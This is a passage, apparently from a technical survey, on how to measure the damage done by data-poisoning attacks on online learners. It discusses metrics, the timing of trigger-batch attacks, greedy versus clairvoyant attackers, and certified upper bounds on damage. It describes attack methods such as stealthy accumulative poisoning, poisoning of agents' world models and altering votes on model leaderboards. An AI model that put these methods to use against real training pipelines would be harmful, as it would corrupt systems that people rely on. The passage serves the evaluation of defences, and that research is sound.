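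*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) makes such a comparison for learners that choose actions with limited resources. In a test with 80,000 rounds, a corruption level of 4,000 raised the robust method's regret by 1.3 percentage points and the non-robust method's by 2.6. The robust method was not given the corruption level in advance, and it was less sensitive at every level tested.

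However, the robust method also had visibly higher regret on clean data, and the paper doesn't conclude that it is better overall. At a corruption level of 4,000, it has the lower total regret only if that extra regret on clean data is below 1.26 points.

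## Other metrics, and when they rank attacks differently

Online error and regret add up mistakes over the whole stream, so they don't show when the mistakes happened. A metric that measures the damage at a particular moment, or the attacker's effort, can rank the same attacks differently.

Suppose a stream has 1,000 clean examples, and without an attack the learner has a steady error rate of 5%, so it makes 50 errors. Attack A inserts 50 poisoned examples just before clean example 101, which raises the error rate to 25% for the next 200 clean examples before it returns to 5%. Attack B inserts five poisoned examples just before clean example 981, which raises the error rate to 50% for the last 20 clean examples. A adds 40 errors and B adds 9, so A is worse by online error. But B is worse by the final model's error rate, which is 50% after B and 5% after A.

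### The metrics

The test error of the final model is the probability that θ(T), the model at the end of the stream, mislabels a fresh clean example:

final error = P(θ(T) predicts a label other than y for x)

This measure suits semi-online attacks, but it depends heavily on where the stream stops. If B's error rate stayed at 50% for another 69 rounds, B would add 31 more errors and overtake A on total errors too. If the learner instead recovered within 30 rounds, a test at round 1,050 would detect no damage in either model.

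Time to recover measures how long the harm lasts after the attacker stops:

recovery time = the smallest r such that e(t) ≤ e₀(t) + δ for every t ≥ s + r

Here s is the first round after the last poisoned example, e(t) and e₀(t) are the errors of the poisoned run and the clean run around time t, and δ is a tolerance. The learner needs 200 rounds to recover from A. For B, we know only that it needs at least 20, because the stream ends before it recovers. Averaging recovery times over only the runs that recovered makes the attacks look milder than they are.

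A single prediction is either right or wrong, so the error around time t has to be an average over a window of rounds. Over the last 20 rounds of attack B the error is 50%, but over the last 100 it is 14%. A long window also makes recovery look slower, because old mistakes stay in the average. With a window of 100 rounds and no tolerance, recovery from attack A would appear to take about 100 rounds longer than it did.

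Attackers who want a particular model θ* can measure how close they got by the distance ‖θ(T) − θ*‖ or by the cosine similarity, which Wang and colleagues used in their semi-online tests. The two metrics can rank attacks differently. If the target is (10, 0), a final model of (1, 0) is 9 away from it and has a cosine similarity of 1, while a final model of (9, 3) is only 3.2 away but has a cosine similarity of 0.95. For a linear classifier that predicts the sign of θ·x, the first attack succeeds completely because its model makes the same predictions as the target. Distance matters more if someone uses the size of the score, for instance as a probability.

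Extra errors per poisoned example measure how efficient an attack is:

efficiency = (errors in the poisoned run − errors in the clean run) / K

where K is the number of poisoned examples and both runs are scored on the same clean examples. The two made-up tasks of Wang and colleagues show how much this can vary. In the task with one feature, the attacker gets at most about one extra error for each poisoned example. In the task with 10,000 features, 100,000 poisoned examples cause at least 490,000 extra errors, or 4.9 each.

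A researcher can also fix the harm and ask how many poisoned examples are needed to cause it:

K(α) = the smallest K for which some attack raises the error to at least α

K(α), the smallest number of poisoned examples needed to reach an error of α, depends on which error is measured. In the invented stream, five examples are enough to raise the final error to 50%, but they leave the online error far below 9%. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on K(α), since a better attack might need fewer examples.

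Finally, the relative loss of performance divides the damage by the clean performance:

relative loss = (M₀ − M) / M₀

where M₀ is the performance without an attack, usually accuracy, and M is the performance under attack.

| Metric | Attack A | Attack B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online error | 9.0% | 5.9% | A |
| Relative loss of online accuracy | 4.2% | 0.9% | A |
| Final model's error | 5% | 50% | B |
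| Highest error over any 20 rounds | 25% | 50% | B |
| Extra errors per poisoned example | 0.8 | 1.8 | B |
| Recovery time | 200 rounds | At least 20 rounds | Unknown |

Relative loss agrees with online error here because both attacks target the same learner. Across learners, it can give a different order. Suppose an attack lowers one classifier's accuracy from 99% to 94% and another's from 60% to 55%. Both lose 5 points, but the relative loss is 5.1% for the first and 8.3% for the second, so the second looks less robust. Yet the first classifier makes six times as many errors as before, while the second makes only 12.5% more.

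### Relative Loss of Robustness

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) combines the relative losses from several attack strengths into one number. The paper tests drift detectors, which monitor a stream for changes and signal when the classifier needs replacing. An attacker can exploit a detector by inserting false data that looks like a real change.

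The study compared a new detector with five existing ones on 12 streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million examples. The new detector trains a small neural network to reconstruct its input and monitors changes in how well it does so. The study paired all six detectors with the same kind of decision tree. In one experiment, the attacker flipped 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the labels. In another, the attacker inserted 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 groups of 250 examples, each group imitating a coherent new pattern.

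The combined measure is called Relative Loss of Robustness, or RLR:

RLR = (1/L) Σ w(l) (M₀ − M(l)) / M₀, summed over the L attack levels

where M(l) is the performance at level l and the weights w(l) add up to 1. The study used equal weights, so each of the five was 0.2.

This formula doesn't match the results. The weights already add up to 1, so the sum is an average, and dividing it by L makes it five times too small. Losses of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% average 6%, but the formula gives 1.2%. Even if the classifier lost all its accuracy at every level, RLR would be only 0.2, but the tables contain values as high as 0.95. The tables also rank the detector with the highest RLR first, although a higher RLR should mean more damage. The later journal version has the same formula and the same values.

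The tables probably show the share of clean performance remaining, averaged over the five levels. On a stream of traffic from hijacked household devices, the new detector's 0.95 would then mean a loss of 5%, and the 0.73 of the weakest detector, EDDM, would mean a loss of 27%. This fits the text, which describes the new detector as the most robust and the inserted groups as more harmful than flipped labels. Subtracting the printed formula from 1 would not explain the tables, because the result could never be below 0.8 and some values are below 0.2.

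Some of the numbers are still hard to believe if performance means accuracy. On a two-class stream of protein data, EDDM scored 0.18 when the attacker inserted groups of examples. That would mean an average accuracy under attack of at most 18%, whereas tossing a coin would give 50%. Korycki and Krawczyk do report that the existing detectors did worse than random guessing. But the strongest of these attacks inserted 25,000 examples into a stream of 9.6 million, about 0.26%, and it is unclear how so little data could make a classifier wrong so often.

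The average ranks printed under the tables have a similar problem. Under label flipping, the detector ECDD came fifth or sixth on 11 of the 12 streams and fourth on the other. That gives an average rank of about 5.2, but the printed figure is 4.12.

The safest finding to take from these results is that the new detector came first on all 12 streams under both kinds of attack. The sizes of the differences are much less certain. Korycki and Krawczyk published a two-page *Correction* (2024) in the same journal, which is worth checking before reusing the numbers.

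Even a correctly calculated relative loss needs the clean performance beside it, for the same reason that attack damage does.

### Damage that waits for a trigger

Attack B was invented to make online error look bad as a metric, but *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents a real attack that works similarly. It prepares the model over many updates while keeping accuracy close to normal, so an operator who monitors accuracy has no reason to step in. A single further update, on the "trigger batch", then does most of the damage.

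In the main demonstration, a network trained for 20,000 updates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and reached 83.38% accuracy. The attacker then interfered with the next 1,000 updates, which left accuracy at 82.09%. One more update, on an ordinary batch of 100 images, reduced it to 27.66%. When the attacker instead poisoned a single batch without preparation, accuracy fell only to 72.07%.

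An ordinary batch can do this because of how gradient descent works. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the trigger batch and v the gradient of the loss on clean validation data. After an update with learning rate β,

new validation loss ≈ old validation loss − β v·g

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so v·g is positive and learning from the batch also reduces the validation loss. During the preparation, the attacker changes the model to make v·g strongly negative while keeping any rise in validation loss within a set limit. With β = 0.1, changing v·g from 4 to −4 turns an expected fall of 0.4 in the loss into a rise of 0.4. The approximation is rough for large changes, but it shows why the model can appear to perform well until the trigger arrives.

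Such a collapse would barely change the online error. The learner predicts the trigger batch before updating on it, so those predictions are as accurate as usual. If the stream ends with that batch, the online error includes none of the collapse. If one more batch arrives, and accuracy was 82.09% on each of the 1,001 batches before it, the average over all 1,002 batches is 82.04%, a drop of 0.05 points. Testing the model after every update would show a fall of 54 points in one step.

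Those dramatic figures probably come from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices send updates to a shared model and the attacker can alter the updates directly. The effect was smaller in the online-learning tests, where the attacker could make only small changes to the images. In the strongest version of the attack, the trigger batch lowered accuracy from 80.17% to 69.08%. Without preparation, a poisoned batch with the same limit on changes lowered it from 83.38% to 80.85%.

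The attack was also less well hidden in these tests. Accuracy fell 14.3 points, from 83.38% to 69.08%, and an operator who knew the expected clean accuracy might have noticed the 3.2 points lost before the trigger arrived. However, the 83.38% baseline was measured at the end of clean training, and a proper clean run would have continued on clean images for as long as the attack lasted.

The trigger makes it hard to say which examples caused the harm. In one online test, an unpoisoned trigger batch lowered the prepared model's accuracy by 8.2 points but raised an unprepared model's accuracy by 0.7 points. Someone who looked only at the last batch before the collapse would wrongly blame unpoisoned data. The poisoned share also depends on which period is counted. In the main demonstration, the attacker could control every example during the preparation, which made up only 4.8% of the training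 up to the trigger.

### How early and how long an attacker must act

Efficiency and K(α) both measure the attacker's effort by the number of poisoned examples. But adding examples may take very little effort for someone who can post as much as they like on a website or open many user accounts. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) measures effort in time instead. Data often come with a date that an attacker can't set freely, such as a publication date, and an attacker can't go back and start an attack earlier.

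They define two quantities:

earliness = end of data collection − date of the first poisoned example + 1

duration = date of the last poisoned example − date of the first + 1

If we date each poisoned example in the invented stream by the clean example that follows it, A has an earliness of 900 rounds and B has an earliness of 20. Both have a duration of one round because each attacker inserted all the poison at once. If A had spread its poison over rounds 101 to 150, its duration would be 50. Clean examples that the attacker removed also count as poisoned examples here.

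These numbers describe what the attacker had to do rather than how much harm followed. Wang and Feizi turn them into a measure of robustness called the robust fraction. This is the share of test examples that no attack within a time limit could make the model mislabel, however much poison it used. It is a kind of certificate because it holds for every attack within the limit.

The temporal aggregation defence trains a separate classifier on each period's data and lets the most recent ones vote. Suppose 24 monthly classifiers vote on the topic of a headline, and any attack started at most eight months ago. The attacker may control the last eight votes but can't change the other 16. If 13 of those 16 are for "politics" and three are for "travel", the attacker can bring "travel" up to only 11 votes, and "politics" still wins. If the 16 split 11 to five instead, the attacker can make "travel"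 win by 13 to 11. No guarantee is possible once the attacker has had 13 months, because the 13 poisoned votes outnumber the 11 clean ones.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 headlines in 41 categories that the news site HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017. For each month from the 37th onwards, the model classified that month's headlines using only data from earlier months, which resembles test-then-train evaluation with a month as the batch. With 24 monthly classifiers, the defence could guarantee correct answers for a sizeable share of the headlines against attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months earlier. It could do the same against attacks that came at any time but lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The second limit is lower because the attacker can choose which months to poison.

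Without poisoning, an ordinary classifier trained on the latest month classified only 54.09% of the headlines in this test correctly. A robust fraction should be compared with that figure instead of 100%, because a headline counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly. A robust fraction of 27% would mean that about half of the baseline accuracy was guaranteed.

The robust fraction is also pessimistic, because it lets the attacker choose a different attack for each headline. A real attacker has to choose one attack for all of them and will usually do less harm. However, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who posts a little poison every month for two years. Wang and Feizi point out that a limit on time can be combined with a limit on the number of examples.

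If each classifier trains on the latest 12 months instead of one, a single poisoned month affects 12 of the 24 votes, so the defence gives very little protection against short attacks. The longer training period also did not improve overall accuracy on these headlines.

### What recent studies report

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use quite different metrics and compare them with different clean results.

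| Study | Main measure | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|
| Nwokoye and colleagues (2026) | Accuracy on network traffic | Clean runs with and without the defence |
| Pawlak and colleagues (2025) | Average accuracy after the last task | The same network without an attack, and offline training |
| *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) | Excess risk | The lowest expected loss of any single model |
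| Phishing study (2025) | Seconds to detect a change and replace the model | Accuracy before the change |
| Hu and colleagues (2026) | Fall in an agent's total reward | Clean data and the environment's true behaviour |

*Hybrid MLOps framework for automated lifecycle management of adaptive phishing detection models* measured time to recover. Its classifier had an accuracy of 99.8% before the researchers introduced web addresses disguised in new ways. The monitoring system detected the change within 18 seconds, and retraining and deploying a new model took another 27. The harm done in those 45 seconds depends on the traffic. At 100 addresses per second and an error rate 20 percentage points above normal, there would be 900 extra errors.

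The disturbance in that test was a new kind of input, so the recovery time is weak evidence of how quickly the system would recover from poisoning. The system retrained on the most recent data, including the disguised addresses. That works well when the new data have correct labels, but if an attacker had poisoned the data, fast retraining would put the poison into the model sooner.

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies agents that plan with a world model, which predicts the outcome of each possible action. The attacker alters a limited share of the recorded outcomes that the agent uses to fine-tune this model. The attacker first searches for a target model that would make the agent plan badly, then uses cosine similarity to choose poisoned data whose gradients point towards that target, because the direction of the gradients matters more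 than their size.

Closeness to the target is therefore only a means to an end, and the researchers measure harm by how much reward the agent loses in the real environment. They also measure how far the poisoned data is from the clean data, and how far the resulting model is from the true behaviour. Smaller distances help the attacker by making the attack harder to detect. The attack caused large losses of reward while the altered data stayed close to the clean data, so using that distance to measure damage would have made the attack look nearly harmless.

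## How strong the tested attack was

Every damage figure so far comes from a particular attack. A better attacker with the same budget might do more harm, so the damage measured with any one attack is only a lower bound:

damage from the tested attack ≤ D*

where D* is the most damage that any attack within the budget can do. In the invented stream, the attack raised the error from 9% to 15%, and a cleverer one with the same 100 examples raised it to 17%. Suppose a researcher had tried only flipped labels and had reached 10%. The defence would have looked very good, but only because the attack was weak.

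Testing several attacks and keeping the most damaging result, as Wang and colleagues did in 2019, raises the lower bound on the damage but doesn't give an upper bound. A successful attack proves that a learner is vulnerable, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the learner can withstand others.

### Attacks that use the order of the stream

Wang and Chaudhuri tried attacks of different strength on the same learners. They used streams of 400 examples from four data sets: artificial two-dimensional clusters, handwritten 1s and 7s, pictures of sandals and boots, and a collection of spam and legitimate email. The learner was online logistic regression, and it started from a classifier already trained on 400 other clean examples. Its learning rate followed one of three schedules:

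- constant, at η₀
- slow decay, η₀/√t
- fast decay, η₀/(0.4t)

All three gave a test accuracy above 90% on clean streams.

An attacker who may alter 40 of 400 examples has about 2 × 10⁵⁵ sets of positions to choose from, too many to try, so the researchers used gradients to guide the search. An error count has no useful gradient, so their attacker uses the logistic loss on 200 validation examples. Maximising that loss can get stuck at a classifier that gives every input the same label. The attacker therefore flips the validation labels and tries to make the learner fit them. It works out what changing one example would do by following the effect through every later update.

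Three attacks differ in how they choose which examples in the stream to change. Incremental repeatedly changes the example with the largest effect until the budget runs out. Interval searches for the best block of consecutive examples. Teach-and-Reinforce uses part of the budget at the start of the stream and spreads the rest evenly over the remaining examples.

For comparison, the researchers included two attacks that make little use of the stream. Label Flip reverses labels at the start, at the end or at random positions, and the researchers reported whichever placement did best. The Offline attack builds poisoned examples for a learner that trains on a fixed data set, and puts them at random positions in the stream.

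Incremental and Interval were generally the most effective attacks for the semi-online goal, and Teach-and-Reinforce was for the fully-online one. Neither of the other two did as well as the best of these three. The gradient-based attacks were highly effective on every data set except the artificial clusters. The table shows where two of the attacks used their budgets.

| Learning rate | Goal | Where Incremental struck | Share of Teach-and-Reinforce's budget spent at the start |
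|---|---|---|---|
| Fast decay | Semi-online | Start | 75% |
| Fast decay | Fully-online | Start | 75% |
| Constant | Semi-online | End | 0% |
| Constant | Fully-online | Start (spread out for images) | 75% (25% for images) |
| Slow decay | Semi-online | End | 0% |
| Slow decay | Fully-online | Start (spread out for images) | 75% (0% for images) |

The attacks did the most harm to learners with fast decay, and they harmed the final model more than the models over the whole stream. Fast decay is risky partly because the learner takes its largest steps on the first examples. With η₀ = 0.1, the rate falls from 0.25 at the first example to about 0.0006 at the last. The first 40 examples get 65% of the total step size, compared with 29% under slow decay and 10% under a constant rate. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no classifier depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging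 the models from the latter half of the run so far, but they did not test this.

The researchers' own attacks also fell short of the maximum. Incremental can alter any examples, including the ones that Teach-and-Reinforce selects, yet it did worse in the fully-online tests. The researchers attributed this to local maxima, where no small change improves the attack but a large one would.

### An attacker who knows the future

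An attack, like a learner, is easier to judge against a baseline. One possible baseline is a clairvoyant attacker, who knows the future data stream or the distribution it comes from. Wang and Chaudhuri gave their attacker the whole stream in advance. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how close an attacker without that knowledge can come to matching the clairvoyant one.

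They treat poisoning as a control problem. The state is the learner's current model together with the example about to arrive, and the attacker's action is to replace that example. Each step has a cost:

cost = w × (distance between the model and the attacker's target) + (size of the change to the example)

The attacker tries to keep the total penalty low, with later steps discounted, and the weight w sets how much reaching the target matters. There is no budget K, so the attacker may alter every example, but each change adds to the penalty.

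A realistic attacker estimates the distribution from the examples seen so far and plans several steps ahead as if future examples came from that estimate. The attacker then carries out only the first step of the plan, sees the next example and plans again. Before the attack starts, a second version uses reinforcement learning to prepare a fixed rule for choosing actions.

In a test with artificial data, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters, at −1 and 1, while the attacker tried to push the learner's estimates to −3 and 3. Lower costs are better for the attacker. The total costs over 500 steps were as follows.

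| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy, minimising the cost of the current step | 3,372 |
| Learned rule | 1,267 |
| Planner | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The planner achieved 99.6% of the clairvoyant attacker's saving, while the greedy attacker achieved only 11%. The greedy attacker made small changes that never moved the model far. The planner made large changes early on, then needed only small ones to hold the model in place. Testing only the greedy attack would have made this learner look quite robust.

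The results were similar on ten real data sets. The clairvoyant attacker always performed best, and the planner matched it on all seven data sets where it could plan 80 steps ahead. On the other three, a limit on computing time cut the planner to 20 steps, and it did worse than the learned rule. An attack can therefore look weak because the researcher limited its computing time.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what ignorance costs the attacker. If the estimated distribution differs from the true one by at most ε in total, the realistic attacker's expected cost exceeds the best possible by at most

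γ c ε / (1 − γ)²

where c is the highest cost of a single step and γ is the discount factor. The experiments used γ = 0.99, which makes the limit 9,900cε. No attacker's total can exceed 100c anyway, so the limit only means something when ε is below about 0.01. For a data set of 1,000 distinct examples, the paper's formula would need about 14 million observations to guarantee that with 95% confidence. The planner came close to the clairvoyant attacker with only 1,000 observations before the attack, so the theorem is far too cautious to explain how well it did.

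### When a greedy attack is enough

The greedy attacker's poor result in 2019 doesn't hold for all greedy attacks. Margiotta and colleagues studied an attacker who changes only labels, blending each clean label with the one the attacker wants:

poisoned label = (1 − a) × clean label + a × target label

The attacker chooses a, and a larger a costs more. The price is C, so the strength of the attack is 1/C.

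The study's greedy attacker looks one step ahead but gives the harm at that step extra weight, to stand in for all the harm that follows. The attacker chooses the weight by simulating the learner on past data. For a linear learner with ten inputs and the study's learning rate, the theoretical weight is 50. With the weight chosen by simulation, the greedy attack performed only slightly worse than the clairvoyant one, and for the simplest learner both attacks moved the model along almost the same path. The extra weight probably explains much of the difference from the 2019 result, although the two studies also attacked different learners in different ways.

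The researchers could not compute a clairvoyant attack on a neural network because the optimisation was too hard. As a result, nobody knows how far the greedy attack falls short of a clairvoyant one on the networks people use in practice.

The study also found that accuracy can collapse suddenly as the attack gets stronger. In the simplest case, a linear learner trains on very large batches and the attacker wants every prediction reversed. The learner's weights settle a fraction

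d = 1/(C + 1)

of the way from the correct weights to their opposites, which makes them (1 − 2d) times the correct weights. At C = 1.1 this factor is 0.048, so the signs are right and the accuracy is 100%. At C = 0.9 the factor is −0.053 and every prediction is wrong. A researcher who tested only the weaker attack would measure no damage at all, although the model was nearly at the point of collapse. The learner's distance from the correct weights would have given a warning that the error rate did not.

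Small batches make the attacker's job easier. For batches of P examples, the greedy attack gives an average distance of

d = 1/(C × P/(P + 2) + 1)

With one example at a time, the average model reaches the halfway point at C = 3, so a third of the strength is enough. This is because the attacker can fit the change to each example instead of applying the same change to a whole batch. If the attacker can reach only a tenth of each large batch, C is effectively ten times as high.

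The attack also sharply reduced accuracy in tests on real images, for logistic regression and three neural networks. None of the learners had a defence, and the theory covers a learner's final state rather than the errors it makes before reaching it.

### Seeing a value and seeing the future

*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studies public leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes. It separates knowledge of the current vote from knowledge of future votes by comparing attackers who must act before an honest vote arrives, attackers who can see the vote and then change it, and attackers who also know every future vote.

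For each claim that one model is better than another, they calculate how many corrupted votes the claim can withstand. The method resembles a gambler who bets on the leading model at every vote. With a bet of size b, a win multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + b/2 and a loss multiplies it by 1 − b/2. A large fortune is evidence for the claim. A forged win adds at most log(1 + b/2) to the logarithm of the fortune, while turning a loss into a win adds

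log((2 + b)/(2 − b))

For b = 0.2 these are 0.095 and 0.201, so an altered vote can do about twice as much damage as a forged one. Overwriting votes blindly sometimes replaces a win with a win, which has no effect, but an attacker who sees the votes can choose to change only the losses.

Knowing the future gives the attacker no further advantage in this setting, because no attack that alters 20 votes does better than changing the first 20 losses, which requires no foresight. In simulations with two equally good models, this attack made the certificate for forged votes wrong in 94% of runs, while the certificate for altered votes was wrong in at most about 5%, as intended. On real votes, claims about clearly separated models could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, or half as many altered ones.

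This agrees with the earlier finding that a good attacker without foresight can nearly match a clairvoyant one. But a vote count is simpler than a classifier. With a constant bet, the gambler's money depends only on how many wins and losses there are, not on their order. Order can matter for a classifier because each update depends on its current weights, so foresight could help an attacker more there.

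### A certificate for a fixed training set

Even a clairvoyant attack isn't proven to do the most damage possible, because the numerical search that finds it can stop at a local optimum. An upper bound on the damage requires a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed attack can exceed that bound.

Steinhardt and colleagues built one for learners that train on a whole data set at once. Let ε be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, and pick any fixed model θ. Then the total loss of the trained model on the poisoned data, divided by the number of clean examples, is at most

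(average clean loss of θ) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any example in the feasible set)

This holds because the learner picks the model with the least total loss, so that model's total loss is no higher than θ's, whatever data the attacker supplies. Suppose θ has an average clean loss of 0.10, its largest loss on an accepted example is 4, and ε is 3%. The bound is then 0.10 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.22. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's average loss on the clean examples is also at most 0.22.

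Their algorithm tightens the bound by repeatedly finding the accepted example on which the current θ does worst and adjusting θ in response. The smallest bound it finds becomes the certificate, and the examples it collects form an actual attack. The training loss under that attack is a lower bound on the worst case. The distance between the two bounds is at most the algorithm's average regret, so if regret grows as √T, using four times as many poisoned examples halves the guaranteed maximum distance.

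The certificate is approximate for new data because it assumes that training loss and test loss are similar, and that the filter doesn't remove important clean examples. With a filter that knew the true class centres, no tested attack raised the error above 4% on handwritten 1s and 7s or on photographs of dogs and fish, even with 30% poisoned data. The certified limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs. On film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, so the attack alone showed that the defence was weak there.

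These certificates don't apply to online learning. They assume that the learner finds the best fit to all the data, so the order of the data doesn't matter. An online learner instead takes one step per example, and an attacker can watch each step.

### A certificate against an attacker who adapts

Bose, Lessard and colleagues study the online case. At each step, the next example comes from the attacker with probability ε and from the clean distribution otherwise. The attacker sees the learner's current model and can send any example from a permitted set. The learner's next model depends only on its current model and the next example, so the attacker faces a Markov decision process, a system whose state changes partly by chance and partly through someone's choices. Here the state is the learner's model and the choice is the poisoned example. The attacker tries to maximize the learner's average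 loss over an endless stream of examples.

Nobody can check every strategy, but a bound needs only one well-chosen function. Let V assign a number to every possible model. The average loss under any strategy is then at most

B = the largest value of ℓ(θ) + E[V(θ′)] − V(θ)

over all models θ and all permitted poisoned examples. Here ℓ(θ) is the current loss, θ′ is the next model, and E is the average over the random draw of the next example. V acts like a record of stored-up harm. An attacker may accept little harm now in order to reach a model that is easy to damage later, and the change in V charges for that.

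This works because, by definition, ℓ(θ) is at most B + V(θ) − E[V(θ′)] at every step. When we add this up over T steps, the values of V cancel except at the two ends, so the total loss is at most TB plus a fixed amount. That amount's contribution to the average loss goes to zero as T grows.

In a small example, a learner estimates an average by moving its estimate θ halfway towards each new number z, so the new estimate is θ′ = 0.5θ + 0.5z. Clean numbers are always 0, but with probability 10% the attacker instead supplies a number between −1 and 1. The loss is θ².

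1. Choose V(θ) = 1.6θ². The expression in the bound becomes −0.2θ² + 0.08θz + 0.04z².
2. It is largest when z = 1 and θ = 0.2, where it equals 0.048. No attacker can cause a higher average loss.
3. An attacker who always sends 1 causes an average loss of 0.04.

The worst case therefore lies between 0.04 and 0.048. Choosing V(θ) = (4/3)θ² + (2/15)|θ| instead lowers the upper bound to exactly 0.04, so the simple attack was the best possible and the whole gap came from the certificate. A bad choice of V can make the bound useless. If V is zero everywhere, the bound is 1, the largest loss any estimate between −1 and 1 can have.

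#### From averages to classifiers

For linear classifiers, Bose and colleagues use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y θ·x), with inputs of length at most 1. The learner shrinks its weights slightly at every step, which keeps the length of the weight vector below a fixed limit. V is again quadratic.

Finding the maximum is harder here because an example changes the weights only if its score is too low. The researchers consider separately the cases where the attacker's example causes an update and where it doesn't. For each clean example, they replace the yes-or-no answer to whether it causes an update with any value between 0 and 1, and replace the resulting products with simpler limits. These shortcuts make the problem solvable, but they can only raise the certificate.

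They used a pretrained network to reduce each image in three datasets to about 30 features, then calculated certificates with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. They also ran three attacks: one large gradient step, several small gradient steps, and a flipped label. The loss under the strongest attack was always below the certificate.

The certificate limits the learner's total loss, so we subtract the clean loss to get a limit on attack damage. It also limits hinge loss rather than errors. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a certificate of 0.3 guarantees an error of at most 30%, and a certificate above 1 guarantees nothing about errors. Because the certificate is for an endless stream, it leaves out the early mistakes that count towards online error in a short stream.

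### Tuning the learner with its certificate

An operator can use the certificate before any attack happens. Bose and colleagues choose the learning rate and the amount of shrinkage that minimise

clean loss + κ × certificate

where κ sets how much robustness is worth. The operator usually doesn't know the data in advance, so they average this over similar tasks. To prepare a learner for telling 1s from 7s, for example, they tuned it on other pairs of digits, such as 4s and 9s.

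Suppose setting A has a clean loss of 0.10 and a certificate of 0.60, while setting B has 0.15 and 0.40. With κ = 0.1 the scores are 0.16 and 0.19, so A is better. With κ = 0.5 they are 0.40 and 0.35, and B is better. The two tie at κ = 0.25.

This is the insurance calculation, but it uses the certificate instead of a measured loss under attack. If an attack has probability p, the expected loss is (1 − p) × clean loss + p × loss under attack, and minimising it is the same as using κ = p/(1 − p). The tie at κ = 0.25 corresponds to a 20% chance of an attack.

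Tuning by certificate, however, can favour settings that are easy to certify over settings that are hard to attack. For example, if A's true worst loss is 0.35 and its certificate is loose, A may be the better choice even when attacks are common. There is some evidence that the certificates track real weakness. In tests on a model that learns to predict people's ratings of chatbot answers, badly chosen settings had high certificates and were also damaged more by actual attacks.

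### Narrow and wide brackets

Together, a tested attack and a certificate give a bracket:

loss under the tested attack ≤ worst possible loss ≤ certificate

In the invented stream, the clean run had an error of 9% and the tested attack raised it to 15%. If a certificate guarantees that no attack can push the error above 18%, the worst possible damage is between 6 and 9 points, which is precise enough for most decisions. If the certificate only guarantees 50%, the range is 6 to 41 points. In that case, the attack may have been weak or the certificate may be loose, and we can't tell which from these two numbers.

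A wide bracket also makes it hard to compare defences. If filter A's worst-case error is between 15% and 50% and filter B's is between 18% and 25%, A did better in the test but B has the better guarantee, and either could have the lower worst-case error.

Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, show that the gap between a tested attack and an upper bound on the damage can be narrow in a simpler, offline problem. They study database indexes that use a straight line to predict where a key sits in a sorted list. An attacker inserts extra keys to make the line fit badly. In 3,000 small cases, they could compute the best attack exactly. A greedy attack, which adds one key at a time, reached at least 93.3% of the maximum error, and their upper bound was at most 9.2% above that maximum. In larger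 cases, where they could not compute the best attack, the upper bound was on average 3% above the greedy result and at most 25% above it.

The greedy attack is not always the best, although earlier researchers had found that it matched an exhaustive search on every data set they tried. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, the best single key to add is 12 and the best one to add after that is 10, which together give a mean squared error of 0.56. Adding 37 and 38 instead gives 0.60, but only an attacker who considers both keys together will find that pair.

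*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to remove all slack from certificates. It uses mixed-integer programming, which searches over combinations of yes-or-no choices and continuous values and can prove that it has found the best one. The attackers it covers can see the model at every training step and adapt to it. They can alter examples but not add new ones, since each poisoned example must replace the original at the same position.

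The upper end of a bracket may not hold unless both ends describe the same attacker. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) separates poisoning, where an attacker has a budget and chooses which examples to hit, from noise, where the attacker can interfere only at random times. By this definition, the attacker in Bose and colleagues' certificate is partly a noise process, because it chooses what to send but not when. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker chooses both. In the one-feature task described earlier, the same amount of poison was harmless when evenly spaced but harmful when concentrated at the start, so a certificate for randomly placed poison may not hold against an attacker who chooses the timing.

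## Changing streams and live systems

The references described so far work best when the same rule connects inputs and labels throughout the stream. In many streams that rule changes, for example because spammers reword their messages or customers' tastes shift. Researchers call this concept drift, and it can make a badly poisoned learner look better than the reference.

### When no fixed classifier fits

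In a stream of 1,000 clean examples whose last 500 inputs repeat the first 500 with opposite labels, every fixed classifier, including the offline optimal one, has an error of exactly 50%. A fixed classifier that is right about an input in the first half is wrong about it in the second, and vice versa.

An online learner can do better than the offline optimum, which has 50% error on these examples, because it relearns after the reversal. Suppose the learner's error is 10% in a clean run and 20% when an attacker adds poisoned examples. The attack did 10 points of damage, but the gap to the offline optimum is 20 − 50 = −30 points. The gap would still be negative if the attacker raised the error to 49%.

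If the reference may switch classifiers once, it can switch at the halfway point and make no errors. The gap becomes 20 points, of which 10 come from learning and 10 from the attack.

### Regret against a moving comparator

Regret theory allows for this by letting the comparator change. If u(t) is the comparator's model in round t,

dynamic regret = Σ ℓ(θ(t), x(t), y(t)) − Σ ℓ(u(t), x(t), y(t))

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* that this definition covers several others. It becomes ordinary regret if u(t) is the same in every round and has the lowest total loss, and switching regret if u(t) may change only a limited number of times.

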